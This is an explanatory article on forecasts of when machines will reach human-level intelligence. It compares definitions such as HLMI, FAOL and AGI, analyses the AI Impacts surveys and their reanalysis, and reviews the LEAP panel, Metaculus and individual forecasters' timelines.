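# When Will Machines Reach Human-Level Intelligence, and Must We First Understand How the Cortex Learns?

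## What exactly is being predicted?

Forecasts of human-level machine intelligence are estimates of when machines will be able to do what people can do, across the range of human mental work or of human jobs. Computer scientists have made these estimates, now called timelines, since the early decades of artificial intelligence (AI). Some current timelines end within two or three years, others run to the end of the century or later, and a few researchers and executives believe machines have already reached human level. Many forecasters base their dates on the view that machines will reach human level only once somebody understands how the cortex learns, or builds something that can do the same job. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, tied the forecast he made in 2009 to that problem.

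Two people who give dates fifty years apart may disagree about the future, and quite often they are also answering different questions.

### Definitions of human level

The most quoted survey dates use definitions from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled machine-learning researchers since 2016. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to leave out anything for which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. It also told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption", an instruction that readers of the headlines tend to miss. The HLMI date is therefore the year in which somebody could build such machines, and hospitals and law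 firms might take decades more to use them.

AI Impacts asked other respondents about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better than people and at lower cost. The researchers put FAOL decades later than HLMI, though one would expect it to come no later, since machines that could manage every task could presumably do every occupation.

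HLMI had an earlier, looser meaning. In a 2014 survey, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Their definition doesn't mention cost and covers only most professions, whereas AI Impacts' covers every task. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on timelines in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, tried to make the looser definition more precise. His machine must match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He pointed out that the numbers depend on what one is worried about. Someone interested in jobs might ask about 70% of occupations at human cost, while someone who fears losing control of AI might ignore cost and ask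 about a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, so the two would be predicting different dates.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more famous term, but it has no standard definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize, a foundation that sets puzzle tests for AI systems, defines it by learning rather than economic value, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

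The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes Legg's distinction between minimal and full AGI. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expects full AGI to arrive three to six years after minimal AGI. He also proposes a test. The system must pass a broad suite of ordinary human cognitive tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must search for a weak point for months without finding one.

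Whether a machine counts as human-level depends heavily on the definition. A hypothetical office agent reads, writes, plans, keeps accounts and learns new software about as well as most people do. It has no body, has never produced an original scientific idea, and costs $400 an hour to run. If Legg's teams found no weakness in it, it would be minimal AGI but not full AGI. It would fall short of HLMI on three counts because it is no better than ordinary workers, costs more than most of them, and cannot do physical work such as roofing. It would meet Muehlhauser's cost limit but fail his definition if more than 5% of occupations require physical work. So a forecaster who predicts minimal AGI in 2028 and one who predicts HLMI in 2060 could agree about every machine built between now and 2060.

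### Why "50% by 2042" is not a prediction of 2042

A careful forecast of an uncertain date is a probability distribution over the possible years, usually with some probability on "never". Most people then publish a single year, and there is more than one way to pick it.

Suppose a forecaster writes these arrival dates on nine cards and thinks each card is equally likely to be correct: 2031, 2033, 2033, 2037, 2042, 2050, 2064, 2090 and 2160. The mode is the most likely date, 2033, because it appears on two cards. The median is the date with as many cards before it as after it, which is 2042. The mean is the sum of the dates divided by nine, which is 2060. All three are valid summaries of the same forecast, but the earliest and latest are 27 years apart.

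The mode, median and mean differ because the distribution is skewed. The arrival date can't be earlier than today but can be very late, so the cards cluster at earlier dates and thin out at later ones. Changing the last card from 2160 to 2250 raises the mean by ten years, to 2070, but doesn't affect the mode or median. Changing it to "never" leaves the mean undefined. This is a good reason to quote the median, as forecasters mostly do.

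Survey answers are skewed the same way. Müller and Bostrom asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists for the year by which HLMI (in the looser sense) had a 50% chance of existing. Muehlhauser reports a median answer of 2050 and a mean of 2072. For a 90% chance, the median was 2070 and the mean 2168. This skew is across people rather than within one person's beliefs, but the effect is the same because a few very late answers move the mean much more than the median.

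The year 2042 comes from the latest AI Impacts survey, whose respondents answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, they collectively give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by then. The chance that it arrives in 2042 itself is presumably a few per cent. If HLMI hasn't arrived by the end of 2042, that alone won't prove the respondents wrong, because they gave that outcome a 50% chance too.

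The 2042 figure may also not be any one person's answer. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts took three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent and fitted a gamma curve to them, a standard curve that rises from zero and slowly levels off. It then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average crossed 50%. This kind of average can hide disagreement. If half the respondents were sure that human-level AI would arrive before 2035 and the other half were sure it would arrive after 2080, the average curve would stay at 50% for the 45 years between, and the crossing year would be almost useless to a reader.

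### Brains and networks

The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, supports perception, language and planning. Its nerve cells signal to each other across connections, and the strength of a connection is how much a signal from one cell raises or lowers the next cell's chance of firing. Experience changes these strengths, and a learning rule is the procedure that determines which ones change and by how much.

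An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, where each connection's strength is a number. A computer trains the network by adjusting those numbers to improve its output. A large language model (LLM) is a very big network trained to predict the next word in text, and the models behind ChatGPT grew out of this method. Engineers know an LLM's learning rule because they chose it, whereas neuroscientists are still working out how the cortex learns.

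### Has it already happened?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. At the press briefing its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Brockman also suggested that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "at best" a "very poorly defined term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said outright that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA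 CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, test or threshold.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI, but OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra meets that definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides the definition into two requirements, breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to work without step-by-step direction, and finds most of the progress in autonomy. It lists OpenAI's own reported scores of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on automating workflows of several steps. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a hostile commentary, adds that OpenAI left out GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, but concedes that the omission doesn't show Astra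 would have done badly.

The most striking evidence in Astra's favour came from an outside foundation, ARC Prize, which tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games. Players get no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on a set-up that let it keep its private reasoning between moves. On the second set-up, at its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize nevertheless wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most situations in the world.

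In the same run, Astra learned the games in fewer actions than people but cost far more. The run cost $17,332 for the whole set, while the human players received about $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one they finished. The set would have to contain nearly a thousand games for the two costs to match. The result of the comparison therefore depends on whether the definition includes "more cheaply", as that of HLMI does, or concerns how much experience a learner needs.

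Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, disputed Huang's announcement by pointing to a test he had already written down. He and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, had listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The strength of this objection is that the test predates Astra. But it is only one of many, and AGI Society, which reviewed decades of proposed tests, concludes that none is generally accepted.

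Some people think AGI arrived several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language", meaning the first LLMs. His argument depends on distinguishing generality from skill. Early LLMs were barely articulate, but people could ask them about anything, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who adopted the term AGI before the companies did, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.

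Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and 22.3% of them, about 23 people, said that AGI already exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. With so few respondents, the true share among researchers could easily be several points higher or lower, even if Cybernews had chosen them at random. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* interprets the result as a sign of lasting disagreement over what AGI means. But the survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. People who read that definition and still disagree must differ about what today's systems can do, or about how wide the range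 of tasks has to be.

All this makes AGI forecasts very hard to settle. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes a yearly *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next twelve months, and he grades them himself a year later. His grading looks fairly strict. He requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, and he gave the previous year's ten predictions two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The last prediction in the October 2026 edition is "AGI 2027". As Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, it doesn't define AGI, so there is nothing to grade it by. Benaich could mark it right if he went by Brockman's view, or wrong if he went by Marcus's. Lee contrasts this prediction with LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters, whose organisers specified in advance that AGI must outdo the top tenth of professionals at non-physical work for no more than five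 times the human cost.

A written definition doesn't settle who judges whether it has been met, or when. Legg's test involves months of searching for faults, so the verdict would come well after the event. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that people at OpenAI once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all". Someone who forecast AGI by 2026 can therefore claim that it has already arrived while someone who forecast 2050 denies it, with no new fact to settle the dispute.

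Forecasts of HLMI are less ambiguous. Nobody has shown a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people, and a model that scores 41.4% on automating office workflows clearly does not. The surveyed researchers gave HLMI even odds of arriving by 2042, and it has not arrived yet, whatever people decide to call Astra.

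## What do surveys of AI researchers say?

The estimate of even odds of HLMI by 2042 comes from the latest in a series of surveys that began in 2009. The respondents study or build AI systems and have watched the technology more closely than almost anyone, but few have practice in forecasting. Their combined estimate has moved 19 years earlier since 2016. When AI Impacts asks about jobs instead of tasks, the date they give is more than half a century later.

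### The dates so far

Seth Baum and two colleagues conducted a small survey of experts in 2009, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom conducted another in 2011. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a larger one. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts, one of them the hundred most-cited AI scientists. Some people at the time worried about superintelligence and others regarded it as science fiction, and they wanted to know how opinion was distributed. The median respondent estimated a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by sometime between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that.

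AI Impacts has asked almost identical questions in each of its surveys, so those surveys are easier to compare with each other than with any that came before.

| Date of survey | Researchers invited | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
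| October 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | Authors at six venues | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025). Katja Grace leads AI Impacts. The dates for the fourth round are those Portfolio took from AI Impacts' paper on it, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 round, a year earlier than Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts' website describes the fourth round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but that can't be right, because the third had 1,198 more respondents.

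The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues found that this shift was much too large to be an accident of sampling. Inviting a wider pool of researchers doesn't explain it either, because the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the rest.

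It's harder to say what the researchers had learned. The surveys also ask about concrete tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good school history essay. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved earlier by only one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Of the 18 tasks that also had a 2016 date, respondents in the later rounds gave later dates for 15, even though by 2023 they had brought HLMI forward by 14 years. The HLMI date is clearly not a sum of their views about particular tasks. Perhaps they concluded from ChatGPT that one system could be good at many things, which would affect their forecast for "every task" much more than their forecast for laundry.

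### From three answers to one year

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two formats of the HLMI question. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimate how many years until HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years format, they estimate how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years.

In the October 2023 survey, some respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years, while others were given fixed numbers of years and asked for the probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the median answer to each question. The medians were 5, 20 and 50 years in the fixed-probabilities format, and 10%, 30% and 50% in the fixed-years format.

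Ana has committed herself to a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073. She hasn't given a probability for 2035 or 2050, and AI Impacts needs one for every year before it can combine her view with Ben's. So it fits a gamma curve, under which the probability that HLMI arrives within t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, taken from x = 0 to x = t/θ.

The number k sets the curve's shape, θ stretches it over more or fewer years, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the probability approach 100% in the long run. With two numbers to adjust, the curve can pass through any two of Ana's points but usually not all three. AI Impacts chooses the curve with the smallest sum of squared misses. For Ana, k is about 1.6 and θ is about 15.5 years. Her curve gives 9.5%, 50.5% and 89.6%, close to the 10%, 50% and 90% she wrote. Ben's best curve fits his answers less well, giving about 13%, 27%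 and 51%.

Ana and Ben's joint date is the year in which the average of their two curves reaches 50%. In 2043 Ana's curve is at 50% and Ben's is at 27%, for an average of 39%. In 2050 the curves are at 65% and 36%, and the average is just over 50%. Their joint date is therefore 2050, while Ana's own 50% date is 2043 and Ben's is 2063. The same procedure gave 2047 when applied to 1,714 curves.

Averaging the years directly would be simpler, but a few respondents' enormous answers badly distort the mean. The mean answer to Ana's 50% question was 1,310 years, and for FAOL it was about 784,000 years.

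Since AI Impacts assigned the question formats at random, the two groups of respondents should have the same opinions on average. Yet Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 17 years, while the fixed-years group's took 34. The headline date of 2047 falls between the two. Fixed-years answers were also later in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and Adamczewski shows the same pattern for a single job. Asked how likely machines were to be able to do a retail salesperson's work by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. Among those asked instead for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, roughly 85% named 2043 or earlier.

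Asking for a probability instead of a year doubles the forecast wait, although the choice should make no difference. Perhaps people asked for a probability start near zero because the event sounds fantastic, while people asked for a year start from today and count forwards.

### What the reanalysis changed

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data, published his code, and questioned most of the steps above, starting with the gamma curve. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%, reducing the chance of failure by then from one in ten to one in five thousand. Such misfits come partly from the squared-miss rule, which treats an error of a few points as equally serious near 50% and near 100%. He replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three points. The combined result barely changed, apparently because most of the original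 fits were acceptable.

He also replaced the average with the median, the middle value of all the respondents' probabilities for a given year. Strong doubt has little effect on an average of probabilities. If two people answer 1% and 10%, the average is 5.5%. If the first person instead thinks the event is ten times less likely and answers 0.1%, the average only falls to 5.05%. The median also distorts the results, because it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle. Adamczewski describes his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low" and says he chose it mainly for convenience.

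His most consequential change was to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he considers them two wordings of one question. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. When he reran AI Impacts' own method on the HLMI answers alone, he got 2031, 2047 and 2110 for the same probabilities. Pooling accounts for nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073, since his other changes barely alter the median years for the separate questions.

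One argument for pooling is that readers mostly see the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported an HLMI or FAOL date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. One objection is that the pooled date, 2073, is a compromise between two groups who gave very different answers, and no respondent was asked a question whose answer would be 2073. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so anyone who objects to pooling should object to 2047 too. That is fair, but it could equally be a reason to trust neither date.

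His other recommendation, to show how much the respondents disagree, is easier to accept. The narrow band around the curve in AI Impacts' graphs shows only how precisely the survey estimates the average, but a casual reader may take it for the range of expert opinion. In Adamczewski's pooled data, a quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

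### Every task or every occupation?

Forecasts differ by 17 years between the question formats. Asking about occupations (FAOL) instead of tasks (HLMI) made the forecast 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in the latest round, so this choice of wording matters far more than any other in the survey. The forecasts are also inconsistent, since FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts also appeared in earlier surveys, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. In the 2023 fixed-probabilities answers, respondents across the whole range of opinion expected FAOL to take about three or four times as long as HLMI. The median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among respondents with unusually short timelines (the 15th percentile), it was 7 years for HLMI and 20 for FAOL, and among those with unusually long ones (the 85th), it was 50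 and 200.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but suggest several possible explanations. One is that AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL group could allow for wars and economic collapse, which would delay or prevent automation.

The published curves allow a rough test of whether the possibility of a permanent collapse explains the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. If everyone regarded HLMI and FAOL as the same event, and FAOL respondents differed only in allowing for such a collapse, the share of arrivals it blocked could only grow over time, because later arrivals have had longer to be prevented. In 2051 the HLMI curve is just above 50% and the FAOL curve is at 20%, so a collapse would have to block about 60% of the arrivals otherwise due by then. By 2110 the curves are at 80% and about 50%, so the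 share falls to a little under 40%. Permanent collapse therefore can't explain the gap. Temporary disruptions could in principle, if the respondents thought a serious one more likely than not by the middle of the century, but that would be a remarkable belief for so many AI researchers to hold.

The word "occupation" may also make respondents think of employers, licences and customers, and so forecast adoption rather than feasibility, even though they were told not to. But if the word alone had this effect, the forecasts for every individual job should be late too, and not all of them are. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that a retail salesperson's job would be automatable by 2043 and a 90% chance by 2073. For all occupations, the median answers for the same years were 2% and 10%.

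That comparison suggests the problem comes from the word "all" and from what AI Impacts asked just beforehand. Respondents in the FAOL group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for it, so they had a hard case in mind when they reached the FAOL question. HLMI respondents weren't asked these questions first, and "every task" may have made them think of typical tasks. Adamczewski's finding that FAOL opinion is polarised fits this account. For 2080 and 2100, the FAOL answers form one cluster near zero and another near 100%, while the HLMI answers don't split this way. One might expect such a split if some people in the FAOL group had picked a last occupation that they think machines can master and others had picked one that they think machines never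 will.

This seems the best explanation, though the evidence for it is indirect. AI Impacts could test it by giving half of the HLMI group the same warm-up questions and seeing whether their predicted date moves towards 2100.

Survey respondents have given late dates for the full automation of labor (FAOL) since the first round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports that round, gives median waits of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL. By 2023 the corresponding fixed-probabilities answers had fallen to 40, 70 and 100 years, still much longer than those for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

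Grace and colleagues also found some support for the earlier date. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But a researcher's own area is again a typical case rather than the hardest one. The HLMI date may be a fair guide to when researchers expect machines to match people at most of what AI researchers work on, but it is probably earlier than they expect machines to match people at every task.

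### Who answers

For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. The response rate had been 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023.

A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raised the usual objection that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the technology's risks and so may not have opened the survey. According to the commenter, these researchers would have answered differently from those who responded.

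A small difference of this kind could change the date considerably. Suppose that the 85% who didn't reply in 2023 would have given HLMI a probability ten points lower, for any given year, than those who did. The true average for 2047 would then be 41.5% rather than 50%. The 2023 curve rises from 50% to 80% over 63 years, slowing as it goes, so including the nonrespondents would make the even-odds date roughly five to eighteen years later.

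Grace argues in *FAQ*, a page of replies to critics, that people's opinions about AI are unlikely to have had much effect on whether they took part. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but many of them had probably left before the third page, where extinction first appears. The survey's overall response rate, also 15%, is ordinary for a survey sent to so many people. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, and suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%.

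Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

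Most of this defends the survey's figures on risk, because critics attack those, and it gives less support to the dates. The 5% risk estimate holds steady among people who haven't thought about the subject, but that is little evidence that the 2047 date does too. A more relevant fact is that only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so people enthusiastic about that question can't have dominated the answers.

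The biases that AI Impacts has identified mostly make the forecast date too late. In 2023 it looked up public details of many people who hadn't replied. Researchers who earned their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and in every round up to then they expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who studied in North America. Researchers at the frontier laboratories are probably under-represented too, because their companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from. Portfolio notes that the leaders of those companies expect much faster progress than the median expert on a separate forecasting panel. If their staff agree with them, a fuller sample would give an earlier date.

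The selection could also work the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that people who choose a career in AI research may be unusually optimistic about what the field can achieve. A higher response rate wouldn't correct for this, because people who were pessimistic enough to choose another career aren't invited to take the survey. Grace doesn't claim that non-response is a solved problem. She suggests paying some invitees much more than $50 and checking whether the additional respondents answer differently.

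Still, the differences between groups of respondents look modest compared with the effect of question wording. Grace puts the inconsistency of the experts' predictions first among the survey's weaknesses and says the forecasts should be treated as rough estimates. Averaging many poor guesses can produce a good one when the errors point in different directions, but it doesn't help when a question shifts everyone's answer the same way. Both the question format and the choice between asking about tasks and asking about occupations appear to do this.

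### Old answers to a moving question

AI Impacts published the 2042 figure 21 months after the researchers had answered, in the same month that GPT-6 Astra came out. Between the previous two rounds, which were less than a year and a half apart, the date moved 13 years earlier. It moved another five years earlier between October 2023 and December 2024. The expected wait fell by 27 years in eight years, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. This trend can't establish what researchers think now, but it would be surprising if the same people gave 2042 again today.

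The small Cybernews poll of October 2026 is newer but a weak substitute, partly because its definition of AGI doesn't mention cost or physical work. Playtech reports that about two-thirds of respondents thought AGI already existed or was at most five years away, including 19.4% who expected it in three to five years. Yet 52.4% said that reaching AGI takes a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% were confident that current methods are enough. The two majorities overlap, so at least 18% of these researchers must believe both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is already here or at most five years away.

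## How do individual forecasters and panels reach a date, and why do they change it?

AI Impacts pays its respondents the same regardless of how accurate their forecasts are, and few of them publicly explain how they reached a date. But forecasting panels and people who publish their own timelines write down their reasons and forecast again when new evidence arrives, so readers can often see what changed their minds. The dates by which the forecasters below give AGI even odds of arriving range from 2028 to 2050, though hardly any two of them define AGI the same way.

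### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey it about once a month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts in the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored.

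Each survey has five or six questions, with background data and written rules for settling them. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, plus prizes for accuracy. The prizes follow a proper scoring rule, which means people maximise their expected reward by reporting what they really believe. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90. This is better than a one-off poll, but the prizes do little to encourage accuracy on a question about AGI, because someone who correctly names 2050 would have to wait a long time for the money.

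Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which this would happen, if it ever does. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the human. A footnote in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) instead sets the bar at beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. That may be loose drafting, but outperforming the best lawyer alive is a harder target than outperforming one at the 90th percentile.

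The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' medians were an 80% chance of agreement and a date of 2047.

Because the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century, it is earlier than the year by which these experts think AGI is as likely as not. An expert who gave exactly the median answers would put the overall chance by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%). That chance would reach 50% in about 2057, roughly halfway between the 2050 and 2065 points. Comparing LEAP's 2050 with AI Impacts' 2042, which has no such condition, therefore understates the difference by about seven years.

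### Forecasting a vote

The institute asked what panellists will think because no official body will announce that AGI has arrived, and without an agreed answer the organisers couldn't score anyone. But forecasting a panel's opinion is different from forecasting what will happen, and in 2025 the institute confused the two.

In LEAP's first survey, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. They then estimated what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. Murphy and colleagues initially reported this expected share as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the error. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, works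 out how much it could matter.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway, because people judge progress differently. She should therefore answer with the share she expects overall, which is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. An expert with the same expectations of the panel who answers 23% must believe that rapid progress has only about a 5% chance.

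Even that depends on the scoring. LEAP penalises the square of the error, so the best answer is the average of the possible shares. If it penalised the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Hardly anyone does this calculation during a survey, and the question was three and a half pages long. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, later admitted he had misread it. Some respondents probably gave a vote share and others a probability, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

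The institute changed its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, who leads the project, defended the question itself. He argued that even an expert who will call any outcome rapid can usefully forecast what his colleagues will conclude, and that the institute can reward him for getting it right. As titotal replies, one number can't separate a belief about AI from a belief about the panel. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel completely gives the same answer as someone who thinks the panellists will vote at random. The proposed remedy is to ask for the probability of rapid progress as well, but score only the forecast of the vote. That seems right, and it would require one more question. titotal accepts Karger's point that the report's main findings rest on many other questions.

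Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. An expert who expected much less progress still had to treat it as the bottom of the scale.

The 2026 AGI question is better designed. It asks for a genuine probability, the chance that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists, but this can differ from the chance that AGI will exist. If an expert thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong, whether or not AGI exists, her answer of 80% implies an 87.5% chance that AGI will exist. The panel might also not agree until some years after AGI is built. And since the organisers have promised only that the surveys will run for at least three years, respondents have to imagine who will be voting in 2050.

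### Definitions before dates

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events. According to its FAQ, each question sets out beforehand which outcomes count. It has two well-known questions on AGI. On 26 July 2026, the site listed a median forecast of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. A newspaper could report either as "the Metaculus date for AGI", although they are about four years apart.

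Another much-quoted date comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees when AGI would have a 50% chance of existing, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and none was later than 2045. The median answer to an optional question about a 25% chance was 2030.

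In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Includes physical jobs? | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | Machines that could do over 90% of 2025's jobs better and more cheaply | Yes | 2033 |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No | 2034 |
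| LEAP experts | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | No | 2050, if the panel agrees before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, FAOL | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Yes | 2098 |

All four concern what machines could do, whether or not employers use them. Alexander forecasts adoption separately. His median estimate is ten years from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it actually does half of them.

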